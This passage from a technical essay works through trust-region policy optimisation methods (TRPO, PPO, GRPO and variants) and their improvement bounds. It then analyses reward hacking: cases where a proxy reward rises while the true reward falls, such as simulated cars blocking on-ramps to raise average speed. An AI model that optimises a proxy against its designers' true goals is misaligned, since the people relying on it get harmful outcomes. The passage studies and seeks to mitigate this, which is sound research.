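Let x be a change in the network's parameters, g the gradient of the surrogate, and F the Fisher information matrix, which holds the second derivatives of the average KL divergence. For small x, the surrogate rises by g·x and the divergence is ½xᵀFx. The best step within the limit is

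x = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g.

For the network of 33,500 parameters that played Atari games in 2015, F has over a billion entries. The conjugate gradient method finds F⁻¹g without storing F, using only products of F with a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Schulman and colleagues found that ten rounds were enough, and by computing the products on a tenth of the data, they reduced the total computation to about that of one extra gradient.

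A line search then corrects for the approximations by starting with the full step and shrinking it until the sampled surrogate has improved and the sampled divergence is within δ. Without this check, the algorithm occasionally took a step that badly degraded the policy's performance. Because the line search checks the surrogate rather than the return, it cannot catch a step that looks good only because the samples are misleading.

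The direction F⁻¹g is the natural gradient, which Kakade had already proposed for reinforcement learning. It accounts for how much a step changes the action probabilities, rather than only how much it changes the parameters, as the ordinary gradient does. Kakade's method multiplies F⁻¹g by a fixed step size 1/λ. The divergence of that step is gᵀF⁻¹g/(2λ²), so it quadruples when the gradient doubles, while TRPO scales its step so that the divergence is always δ.

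Under the same approximations, the theorem's penalty would also produce a fixed step size, 1/C, so in this respect TRPO is further from the theorem than the older method. Near a good policy, where the gradient is almost zero, a penalised step shrinks towards zero, but TRPO still proposes a step of the full size δ, in a direction that may be mostly noise.

### The 2015 experiments

Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on simulated robots that learned to swim, hop and walk, with δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and five runs per task. Training the hopper took 200 updates, each using a million simulated steps. TRPO solved every task. The natural gradient did well on the swimmer and on balancing a pole on a cart, but it never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward, even with the best step size from a search in factors of three. The two methods differed only in how they set the step size, so this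 is fairly direct evidence that a fixed limit works better than a fixed penalty.

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" could test the maximum-KL constraint only on the cart-pole task, with a linear policy of six parameters. Learning was somewhat slower than with the average-KL constraint, and the paper concluded that the two have similar effects. The evidence is thin, because a policy with six parameters can hardly change its behaviour in one rare state without changing it elsewhere, so the test could not have revealed the harm that an average might hide.

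In tests on seven Atari games, with one run per game, TRPO beat deep Q-learning on four, mostly by small margins, but did far worse on Breakout (10.8 against 168) and Beam Rider (1,425 against 4,092). A method that combined tree search with supervised training beat TRPO on all seven. A second version of TRPO, which restarted the simulator from chosen states to try several actions in each, scored 7,733 on Q*bert against 1,974 for the ordinary version, but scored lower on four other games. Schulman and colleagues emphasised that the same method could learn both to walk and to play games from images.

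### How far one step can fall

Achiam and colleagues worked out the worst that a trust-region step can do. The current policy lies inside its own trust region and has a policy advantage of zero, so the policy that maximises the surrogate has a policy advantage of at least zero. Their average-divergence bound then leaves only the penalty, and Pinsker's inequality expresses the penalty in terms of δ:

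J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ −√(2δ) · γε/(1−γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average advantage. The right-hand side is never positive, so the result limits how far the return can fall but does not guarantee improvement. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound allows a fall of 1,400, even though discounted rewards between 0 and 1 cannot add up to more than 100. Limiting the fall to 1 would require a δ of about 5 billionths.

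An ε of 1 is pessimistic for a small step. If instead the KL limit held in every state and no action had an advantage above 1, the total variation distance would be at most 0.071. The penalty in the 2015 theorem would then be 198, still about twice the largest possible return.

The result also covers TRPO, although Achiam and colleagues take the KL divergence in the opposite direction, since Pinsker's inequality holds either way.

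### Clipping in PPO

PPO, which Schulman and a different group of colleagues introduced in 2017, needs only ordinary gradients. It takes many small gradient steps on the same batch of data and changes the objective so that large moves stop paying. Each sampled action contributes

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1−w, 1+w) · Â ),

where Â is the estimated advantage, w is the clip width, often 0.2, and clip(·) cuts ρ off at the two ends of the interval. If the advantage is positive, the contribution grows with ρ up to 1.2 and is flat beyond that. If it is negative, the contribution grows as ρ falls to 0.8 and is flat below. When an action's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the unclipped value, so the gradient can still correct the mistake.

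Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* that this rule does not define a trust region. All the ratios start at 1, where clipping has no effect, so the first gradient step is the same as it would be without clipping. That step can overshoot the interval, since its length depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the surrogate. A sample whose ratio has overshot has zero gradient, so it does not pull the ratio back. Gradients from other samples still change the shared parameters and can push the ratio further out.

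Even if clipping kept every ratio ρ between 0.8 and 1.2, it would not guarantee an improvement. The total variation distance in a state is half the average of |ρ − 1| over the old policy's actions, so the distance would be at most 0.1. At a distance of 0.1, the theorem's penalty is 396 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

Tan and colleagues also note that a body of theory called mirror learning gives the clipped objective a guarantee of monotonic improvement. With exact advantages, the current policy's clipped contributions average to zero in every state, so a policy that maximises the clipped objective separately in each state must average at least zero there. A clipped contribution never exceeds ρÂ, so the new policy's average advantage is also at least zero in every state and, by the performance difference lemma, the return cannot fall. Exact policy iteration never lowers the return for the same reason,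 even though it puts no limit on the size of its steps. The argument no longer holds once the advantages are estimates or a single network has to serve all states.

### What happens inside the algorithms

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) examined the gradient estimates that TRPO and PPO rely on. Standard implementations collect about 2,000 steps per update, whereas the 2015 TRPO paper used a million for its hopper task. They compared these small-sample estimates with an approximation of the true gradient from ten million steps. The two often pointed in quite different directions, more so on harder tasks and later in training, and their correlation was sometimes zero or negative. The agents still improved. A weak positive correlation is enough for progress on average, but it does not guarantee that each update improves the policy.

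The value network, which supplies the advantages, fitted its training targets well, but on a walking task its predictions differed from the actual returns by about 50 per cent. It was still useful, since agents without it earned almost ten times less reward.

Ilyas and colleagues also plotted the surrogate against the actual return along the direction of each update. The two agreed early in training, but later, at the usual sample size, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the return. With several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the return much better, but PPO's update direction still consistently lowered the return. So much of TRPO's mismatch comes from sampling noise, while PPO's objective seems to be a poor guide to the return even when it is estimated well.

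In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) asked why PPO usually scores higher than TRPO. They found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentions or omits, including reward scaling, observation normalisation, a special weight initialisation, a learning rate that falls during training, and a cap on gradient size. They then ran both algorithms with and without such additions, training at least 80 agents for each figure.

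| Algorithm | Code-level additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Walker2d, the additions changed the score by up to 557 points, while the choice between PPO and TRPO changed it by up to 242. The choice of algorithm still mattered on Humanoid, where TRPO with the additions scored 28 per cent higher than PPO.

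Rawat reports that PPO performs indistinguishably with and without clipping. The Humanoid results fit this, but on Walker2d the version without clipping scored 13 per cent lower, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The grid search also gave that version learning rates ranging from a fifth to less than a seventh of PPO's. A learning rate that is lower or falls over time also makes the steps smaller. Engstrom and colleagues gave TRPO a KL limit that could change over time as the counterpart to a falling learning rate. Their results show that clipping is not essential, but not that limiting the step is unnecessary.

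They also measured how far each update moved the policy on Humanoid. Under PPO, with or without the additions, the largest probability ratio in each update regularly exceeded the clip limit, yet the average KL divergence stayed small. The KL divergence rose throughout training without the additions, but with them it peaked halfway through and then fell, although the clipped objective was the same.

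*Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (Sun, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) found that PPO's probability ratios ρ grew without bound, while TRPO's stayed within a fixed band. The paper's method caps each sample's gain (ρ − 1)Â at 0.01 and sets no limit on divergence. It beat both algorithms on five of six robot tasks. The paper derives it from an improvement bound whose penalty contains the largest |(ρ − 1)A|. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is almost twice the largest surrogate gain possible for the same value of that maximum, so the bound cannot guarantee any improvement and does not explain the method's success.

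Tan and colleagues also tested the step length by multiplying the total change from one round of PPO by a factor between 0.1 and 4 before applying it. A factor of 1 gives standard PPO. Compared with a baseline given 600 tuning trials per task, other factors improved scores by 5 to 10 per cent on Brax, a set of simulated robots, and on Jumanji, a set of planning problems and games. They did not help on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. So on Brax and Jumanji, PPO's inner optimisation evidently does not stop at the best step length.

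Later studies of the code support Engstrom and colleagues' main finding. Rawat cites one with 250,000 trained agents, in which observation normalisation, weight initialisation and a falling learning rate accounted for most of the variation in results. Another listed 37 details needed to reproduce PPO's Atari scores.

### Clipping for language models

PPO's clipping rule is now widely used to train language models, commonly in a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to each prompt, and the advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's average. GRPO then clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one.

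Qi and colleagues argue that this ratio measures change poorly when the vocabulary is large. If one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and the rule clips it, although less than 0.01 of the probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and the rule does not clip it, although 0.19 of the probability has moved. The total variation distance is an average over all tokens, but PPO in effect estimates it from a single sampled token.

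A second problem comes from the software. An inference engine generates the responses quickly, and a separate training engine computes the gradients. Even with identical parameters, the two engines assign slightly different probabilities because of rounding and small differences in implementation. For rare tokens, the ratio between these probabilities varies wildly even before any learning, although the difference between them stays small.

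Qi and colleagues therefore replace the ratio test with a divergence test in divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO). DPPO blocks a token's gradient if the update would move the token's probability further from its old value and the divergence already exceeds a threshold. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the change in the sampled token's probability.

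Qi and colleagues tested DPPO's stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could already solve, so a stable algorithm should reach 100 per cent. DPPO came close, but methods with no limit on the step collapsed, even though learning rates in this field are as low as one millionth. To find the cause, the researchers added a single rule to an unstable method. The rule blocked an update only when it penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by more than 0.5. This was enough to stabilise training, although it blocked at most 0.5 per cent of updates. A threshold of 0.8 was not enough. Qi and colleagues suspect that harsh penalties on tokens the model considers likely damage what it has already learned.

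These experiments agree closely with the theory on which policy to measure distance from. The bounds use the policy that generated the data, whereas many training programs clip relative to probabilities that the training engine recomputes afterwards. When Qi and colleagues made only that change to DPPO, the mismatch between the training engine and the engine that generated the data grew, and performance collapsed.

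*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, from October 2026, combines these rules in one scheme with two choices, the divergence measure and the way to estimate it from one sampled token. It compares twelve combinations on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base, with four test sets each for mathematics and programming. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Rule | Mathematics | Programming |
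|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.2 | 28.3 |
| GRPO: limit on the ratio | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| DPPO: limit on the change in probability | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| Best: limit on the log ratio times the old probability | 41.5 | 59.7 |

The gain from DPPO is large in mathematics and small in programming. Both successful rules are looser than ratio clipping. The change in a token's probability is its old probability times |ρ − 1|. Since the old probability is at most 1, a limit of 0.2 on the change is never stricter than a limit of 0.2 on |ρ − 1|, and the experiment used 0.2 for both. The best rule is even looser for rare tokens. Its threshold is 0.22, so a token with an old probability below about 0.09 could rise to 1 without reaching it, and only a separate cap of 10 on all ratios limits the rise. Both rules also allow the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 that Qi and colleagues present as dangerous.

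The higher scores in this comparison therefore come from giving rare tokens more freedom, not from keeping the policy closer to the old one. Qi and colleagues found the same when they removed the ratio limit for tokens with a probability below 0.1, which sped up training considerably. They had to remove the limit on both increases and decreases in probability. Removing it only for decreases gave fast early progress, but the model's choices then became too uniform and performance dropped.

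*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies the clip width with the advantage instead of keeping it fixed. If one response out of eight is correct, its advantage is 7/8, and if seven are correct, each has an advantage of 1/8. Under a KL limit, the ideal ratio for a response grows exponentially with its advantage, so the clip range should be wider for a rare correct answer. In the paper's September 2026 results, a small reasoning model trained this way solved 44.0 per cent of attempts at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 41.3 per cent with a fixed width. That difference is less than one of the competition's 30 problems.

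In this experiment, the rule clips the average ratio per token over a whole response, at widths between 0.00007 and 0.0003. Even these small widths allow large changes over a long response. With 10,000 tokens, an average ratio of 1.0003 makes the whole response 20 times more likely.

### Whether the theorem or the engineering explains the stability

The constants in the theorem explain very little about which limits work in practice. In Engstrom and colleagues' grid search, TRPO worked best with limits between 0.04 and 0.13, which is 4 to 13 times the 2015 value of 0.01. At a limit of 0.07, Achiam and colleagues' result allows the return to fall by up to about 3,700, even though the return cannot exceed 100. For language models, the finite-horizon bound guarantees an improvement over 1,000 tokens only if the total variation distance stays below about 0.001 at every token, but a threshold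 500 times larger was enough to stop the collapse.

The theorem also doesn't determine which rule to use. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* proves a version for a family of divergences, with a different constant for each. Every version guarantees improvement for small enough steps, so the ranking in the table comes entirely from experiments.

The theorem's qualitative claim, that the surrogate is accurate close to the policy that produced the data and becomes unreliable further away, has more support. It follows from the matching slopes alone, which Kakade and Langford knew in 2002, and needs no constant. The natural gradient's failure on the hopper, the collapse of language models trained without a limit and the importance of measuring from the right policy are all consistent with it. So is the fact that clipping, a low learning rate and a KL limit can replace one another in many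 settings, since each keeps the steps short. Good normalisation and initialisation seem to matter instead because they improve the estimates and the optimisation at any step length.

New work still uses the theorem mainly as motivation. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends it to language-model agents whose networks are disturbed, for example by pruning, which removes parts of a network to reduce computation. Removing a fifth of the channels in the model's feed-forward layers made one agent fail almost completely on a shopping task. The extended theorem guarantees that an update has at least a 95 per cent probability of helping if the certified average gain is more than about 4.4 times the standard deviation of the gain across disturbances. The paper's algorithm estimates how sensitive each channel is, adds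 less noise to the sensitive ones during training, and otherwise uses PPO's clipped objective.

In practice, the closest substitute for the theorem's limit is measuring the divergence during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general overview, recommends tracking the approximate KL divergence even when the algorithm uses clipping, because the policy can still change destructively. The threshold for concern depends on the task, the network and the amount of data per update, and practitioners find it by trial.

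## Which reward the guarantee is about

Every guarantee so far concerns J, the return under the reward that the agent trains on. An agent that maximises a surrogate objective L can fail in two ways. L can rise while J falls, or J can rise while J_true, the return under the true reward, falls.

### Two gaps

The gap between the surrogate L and the return J is already a case of Goodhart's law. In the two-state example, the bad candidate has a surrogate of 10 and a return of 1. Small steps guard against this kind of over-optimization. Fresh data also helps, because the agent builds a new surrogate around its current policy after each update.

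Neither remedy applies to the gap between J and J_true. The proxy reward stays the same function however far the policy moves, and the proofs never compare it with the true reward. Rewards enter the theorems only through bounds on their size, such as the largest reward R in conservative policy iteration or the largest reward ξ in the bound that Qi and colleagues prove for text generation. If a sign error made the proxy reward the exact negative of the true reward, every theorem would still hold, and an algorithm that met their conditions would lower the true return at each update by exactly as much as it raised J.

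The two gaps are easy to confuse because practitioners use KL limits against both. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, separate the two uses. In TRPO and PPO, the limit keeps the new policy close to the one that collected the data, so that the estimated advantages stay reliable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward function learned from people's judgements, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues regard the advantages in RLHF as accurate. The main purpose of the penalty is to limit the effect of errors in the learned reward, which come from too little data, human biases and other sources.

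*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the one whose samples trained the reward model. The paper adds that the penalty limits how much the policy can learn. A training run can use both this penalty and a limit on each update. The update limit moves with the policy, while the penalty stays anchored to one policy. The penalty can still fail if the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare.

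### What one update can do to the true return

The two-sided bound that Achiam and colleagues proved holds for any reward function, so it holds for the true reward even though the agent never observes it. Let 𝔸_true be the new policy's policy advantage under the true reward, ε'_true the largest absolute value of its average true advantage in any state, and T̄ the total variation distance between the two policies, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. The bound then becomes

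|J_true(π') − J_true(π) − 𝔸_true/(1−γ)| ≤ 2γε'_true T̄/(1−γ)².

In the version for J, the algorithm picks π' so that the policy advantage is positive. Under the true reward, 𝔸_true can have either sign. If the two policies are at most a total variation distance α apart in every state, the new policy moves at most α of the probability from the best action to the worst, so 𝔸_true can be as low as −2α·max|A_true|. The right-hand side is at most 4γα²·max|A_true|/(1−γ)². For small steps, the first-order term therefore determines whether the true return rises or falls, and the theorem bounds only the second-order error.

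The performance difference lemma limits the damage more directly. The new policy's average true advantage is at least −2α·max|A_true| in every state, whichever states it visits, so

J_true(π') ≥ J_true(π) − 2α·max|A_true|/(1−γ).

A KL limit of 0.01 in every state allows α up to 0.071. With γ = 0.99 and true advantages of at most 1, a single update can lower the true return by about 14, out of a maximum of 100 if true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The limit bounds the loss per update but does not guarantee any improvement. Halving α halves the possible loss but also halves the first-order gain in J, so achieving a given rise in J can lower the true return as much in small steps as in large ones.

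In the two-state example, suppose action b still earns a proxy reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0, and the two rewards agree on everything else. Under the initial policy, b's advantage is +0.5 for the proxy reward and −0.5 for the true reward. If the agent moves at rate α towards the policy that is optimal for the proxy, which plays b in X and c in Y, the proxy return J changes by +5α/(1+0.9α) and the true return J_true by −5α/(1+0.9α).

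| First step towards the proxy's optimum | α | Change in J | Change in J_true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | 0.00125 | +0.006 | −0.006 |
| Safe policy iteration, one step size | 0.056 | +0.265 | −0.265 |
| Exact policy iteration | 1 | +2.63 | −2.63 |

The guarantee that J will not fall holds for all three methods. The most cautious method loses the least true return because it raises the proxy return the least.

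For a trust-region step, the limit δ and the direction of the step play separate roles. Let g be the gradient of the surrogate, h the gradient of J_true and F the Fisher matrix that TRPO uses. Putting TRPO's step into the first-order change h·x gives

change in J_true ≈ √(2δ) · √(hᵀF⁻¹h) · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between g and h when F⁻¹ defines lengths and angles. The limit δ scales the change, and θ determines its sign. While θ is below 90 degrees, an update raises both returns. Once θ passes 90 degrees, each further update lowers the true return. This matches the typical course of reward hacking.

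Experiments in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) show this pattern. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, while the true reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. Two general methods for smoothing the optimisation delayed the collapse, with true rewards of 0.39 and 0.44 after the first pass, but both ended at zero. The paper's method keeps training aligned with a clean trajectory by projecting the updates onto a few trusted directions. With five such directions, the true reward was 0.518 after one pass and 0.529 after two. With a single direction, the proxy did not saturate within 400 steps, though the policy had less room to adapt. The method works by using information about which directions are safe, which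 a limit on step length does not provide.

### When a gain on the proxy is a true gain

To say anything about J_true, one has to assume something that ties the two rewards together. The simplest assumption is that the proxy reward is within κ of the true reward for every action in every state. Then J and J_true differ by at most κ/(1−γ) for every policy, and if an update raises J by Δ,

J_true(π') − J_true(π) ≥ Δ − 2κ/(1−γ).

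The bound holds for a step of any size, and also between the first and last policies of a training run, so the loss term does not grow with the number of updates. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, the loss term is 2, so a run that raises J by 50 raises the true return by at least 48. The guarantee is much weaker for a single cautious update. With advantages up to 1, the 2015 theorem guarantees a gain of at most about 0.25 per update, and κ would have to be below 0.00125 for a gain of that size to guarantee that the true return rises.

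Uniform accuracy is a strong requirement. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states in many realistic cases of reward hacking. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when the cars drive much as humans do. A policy trained on average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so the highway flows freely while the cars behind the blockage wait indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to about −57,000.

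So a more realistic assumption is that the proxy is accurate on the states and actions that some policy visits. For example, fitting a reward function to data makes its average error small on the distribution the data came from, but leaves its error elsewhere unknown.

Suppose the current policy is the one on whose visits the proxy is accurate, with an average absolute error of κ, and let E be the largest error anywhere. How much of this accuracy does the next policy inherit? Its average error exceeds κ by at most E times the total variation distance between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state. This distance has two sources. The shift in visited states contributes at most γT̄/(1−γ), by the argument behind safe policy iteration, and the different choices in the same states contribute at most T̄. Together they make T̄/(1−γ),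 so

average error under the next policy ≤ κ + E·T̄/(1−γ).

Dividing by 1−γ turns average errors into errors in the return, and the true gain is at least

Δ − 2κ/(1−γ) − E·T̄/(1−γ)².

A divergence limit therefore gives some protection against reward error if the proxy was accurate for the current policy, but the protection is weak at practical step sizes. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and E = 1, a step of T̄ = 0.0025, about the best that the 2015 theorem can certify, could raise the average error from 0.01 to 0.26. At T̄ = 0.071 the formula gives a bound above 7, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed E.

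These limits are not just the result of a loose proof. In the modified two-state problem, c keeps the agent in Y. If the proxy is wrong about b and about everything in Y, the current policy never encounters an error, but a policy that plays b with probability α spends a fraction α/(0.1+0.9α) of its discounted time where the proxy is wrong. For small α this is about 10α, exactly what the formula allows. In the original problem the agent soon returns to X, and if only b has the wrong reward, the fraction is about α.

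The new loss term is first order in the step, like the gain. If no proxy advantage exceeds 1, the first-order gain is at most 2T̄/(1−γ), and the loss term can be E/(2(1−γ)) times as large. At γ = 0.99 that ratio is 50E, so even if the proxy has no error on the current policy's visits, the inequality can guarantee a true gain only if the proxy's error everywhere else is below 0.02. That is close to assuming uniform accuracy again. The inequality is more useful for working out how soon somebody has to check the proxy again. Without a new check, the losses from successive updates add up.

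*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) makes the weaker assumption that the true reward has a given correlation with the proxy. Its method trains the agent to do well under the worst reward with that correlation.

### Rewards that never disagree

A proxy could be badly wrong about the size of the true return and still be safe, as long as it ranked policies correctly. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Ties do not count as disagreement. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable, and raising one return can never lower the other.

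"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. The proof relies on the return being a linear function of the occupancy measure. The policies that tie with a given policy under one reward therefore lie on a flat surface through its occupancy measure, and those that tie under the other reward lie on a second flat surface through the same point. If the surfaces differ, they cross, and some points near the crossing have a higher return under one reward and a lower return under the other. Each of these points is the occupancy measure of some policy, because a small region of policies fills a small region of occupancy measures. For an unhackable pair, the surfaces must therefore coincide, and the rewards then agree on every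 comparison.

The argument uses only a small region of policies, so the result often still holds when the agent is restricted to a smaller set. Skalse and colleagues show that it holds among only nearly optimal policies, or among only nearly deterministic ones. The same reasoning applies to a trust region. However small δ is, the region around a policy that gives every action some probability contains two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite ways, unless the rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

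*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same theorem through gradients. If the gradients of two returns at some policy point in different directions, some small enough step raises one return and lowers the other. This version is useful for neural networks because it works directly on their parameters. A network with few parameters can represent only a thin slice of all policies, which may contain no full region. For such sets, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an interesting unhackable pair and one that doesn't. The gradient argument still gives a small harmful step there wherever the gradients point in different directions.

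A proxy can be unhackable when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can clean rooms with any probability. It then gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic with probability 0.9 than for cleaning the kitchen for certain, although the true rewards are 0.9 and 1.

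For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, two rewards that each rank one policy above the other are either equivalent, because they give the same ranking, or hackable, because they give opposite rankings. The finite-set result is of little help to a method that takes small steps, since gradual change requires a continuum of policies.

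Skalse and colleagues say that the theorem is arguably too strict. It treats a tiny disagreement like a catastrophic one, and it counts behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. They write that the hackability of two rewards is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Harmful directions exist at almost every policy, but the proxy's own gradient is one of them only when the angle θ exceeds 90 degrees. The theorem rules out a guarantee that every update which raises the proxy is safe.

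One can relax the standard by ignoring a disagreement between the two rewards if the gap between the policies is at most ε under either reward. Uniform accuracy then suffices, because two returns that never differ by more than κ/(1−γ) cannot rank a pair of policies in opposite orders with both gaps larger than that. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a similar result for an agent that trains in an inaccurate simulator, where the bounds apply to the simulated return. For rewards between 0 and 1, if the simulator's next-state probabilities are within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the real ones, disagreements larger than 1 are impossible as long as 1/(1−γ) is at most 11, which includes γ = 0.9 but not γ = 0.99.

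### Constraints and the costs they cover

Designers who know of a specific harm can state it as a cost and limit it. In constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues built on their bound, each update maximises the surrogate for the reward within a trust region of size δ, subject to a second surrogate that keeps the expected discounted cost J_C below a limit d. The upper half of the two-sided bound then shows how far the real cost can overshoot:

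J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε_C/(1−γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. This is their earlier limit on how far the return can fall in a trust-region step, applied to a cost.

The guarantee is numerically weak. The experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, which makes the overshoot term about 5,600·ε_C. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state can't accumulate a discounted cost above 200, so the bound is informative only if ε_C is below about 0.035. In practice, CPO did far better than the bound guarantees and kept the cost close to its limit in all the environments. In some, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. In others, they collected apples while avoiding bombs. A safety margin was partly responsible for the results,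 because in most tasks the constrained cost also included the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

TRPO, with the same limit on each step, broke the constraints because its reward did not depend on the strip or the bombs. Adding the cost to the reward as a penalty with a fixed weight was unreliable. For a four-legged robot in the circle task, a weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. CPO calculates the weight at each update, which removes one source of misspecification.

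Designers still have to write the cost function. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained methods only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. Achiam and colleagues motivate their work with a factory robot arm that could damage itself or the plant around it, or injure people nearby. If the cost function records damage to the arm and the plant but not injuries, the bound on J_C still holds but does not protect people.

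## How small steps add up

A trust region is centred on the latest policy, so it moves with each update. TRPO limits the average KL divergence to 0.01 per update, which allows an average total variation distance of up to 0.071. Over 15 updates in the same direction, these distance limits add up to 1.06. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so from then on the summed limit no longer restricts how far the policy can be from where it started. Schulman and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 500 updates.

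A policy can use up this allowance quickly. Suppose an agent starts by choosing evenly between two actions and always moves in the same direction, under a limit of 0.01 nats per update. After ten updates it plays the favoured action 99 per cent of the time. The ten limits sum to 0.1 nats, but the divergence of the last policy from the first is 1.64 nats. For small steps, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so ten equal steps in one direction produce about a hundred times the divergence of one step. Steps in random directions would partly cancel, but a fixed reward tends to push the policy the same way each time.

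### Many small steps or one large one

In a problem with a single state, the policy after any number of updates has an exact formula. The agent picks an action a, receives a reward r(a), and the episode ends. Language-model training fits this description if we treat the prompt as the state and a complete response as the action. Since nothing follows the action, γ is effectively 0 and the surrogate objective equals the return. The penalty in the 2015 theorem has γ as a factor, so it is zero and the guarantee is exact.

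Suppose each update chooses π' to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the current policy π:

Σ_a π'(a) r(a) − (1/η) · D_KL(π'‖π),

where a larger η means a weaker penalty and a bolder step. Let Z = Σ_a π(a) exp(η r(a)), and define

π_new(a) = π(a) · exp(η r(a)) / Z.

Writing out the logarithms gives D_KL(π'‖π_new) = D_KL(π'‖π) − η Σ_a π'(a) r(a) + ln Z. The objective therefore equals (ln Z − D_KL(π'‖π_new))/η. Only the divergence depends on π', and it reaches its minimum of zero when π' = π_new, so π_new maximizes the objective. The update multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

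The next update multiplies by the same factors again, so after k updates

π_k(a) ∝ π_0(a) · exp(kη r(a)).

One update of strength kη from the starting policy gives exactly the same result as k updates of strength η. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove for language models that K exact steps with penalty weight β end at the optimum for a single step with weight β/K. Halving η leaves the path unchanged but doubles the number of updates needed to reach any given policy on it. A hard limit on D_KL(π_new‖π) also keeps the agent on this path, with η adjusted at each update so that the divergence equals the limit.

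Shu and colleagues use the result to find correct answers that a model rarely produces. If a correct answer has probability 0.001 and earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0, five updates with η = 1 raise its probability to 0.13. Each new batch of samples then contains more correct answers to learn from, whereas a single large step can learn only from the original samples. In the same way, repeated updates raise the probability of a rare answer that the proxy reward overrates.

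Let s = kη be the total strength. The derivative of π_s(a) with respect to s is π_s(a) times the difference between r(a) and the current average reward. Summing over actions gives the rate at which each return changes along the path:

- the proxy return changes at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy reward under the current policy;
- the true return changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the proxy and true rewards under the current policy.

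The proxy return never falls because a variance is never negative, but the covariance can change sign as the policy moves. The covariance plays the same role here as the cosine of the angle between the two gradients in a trust-region step.

### A rare action that the proxy overrates

Suppose the starting policy chooses among three actions. The ordinary action has probability 0.899 and earns 0 under both the proxy reward and the true reward. The good action has probability 0.1 and earns 1 under both. The overrated action has probability 0.001, a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −10. Under this starting policy, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.53, so the proxy looks like a reasonable guide.

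With η = 0.1, each update is small. The proxy rewards span a range of 2, so their variance is at most 1. The KL divergence of any update is therefore at most ½η² = 0.005, half of TRPO's limit. In this example the divergence stays below 0.002.

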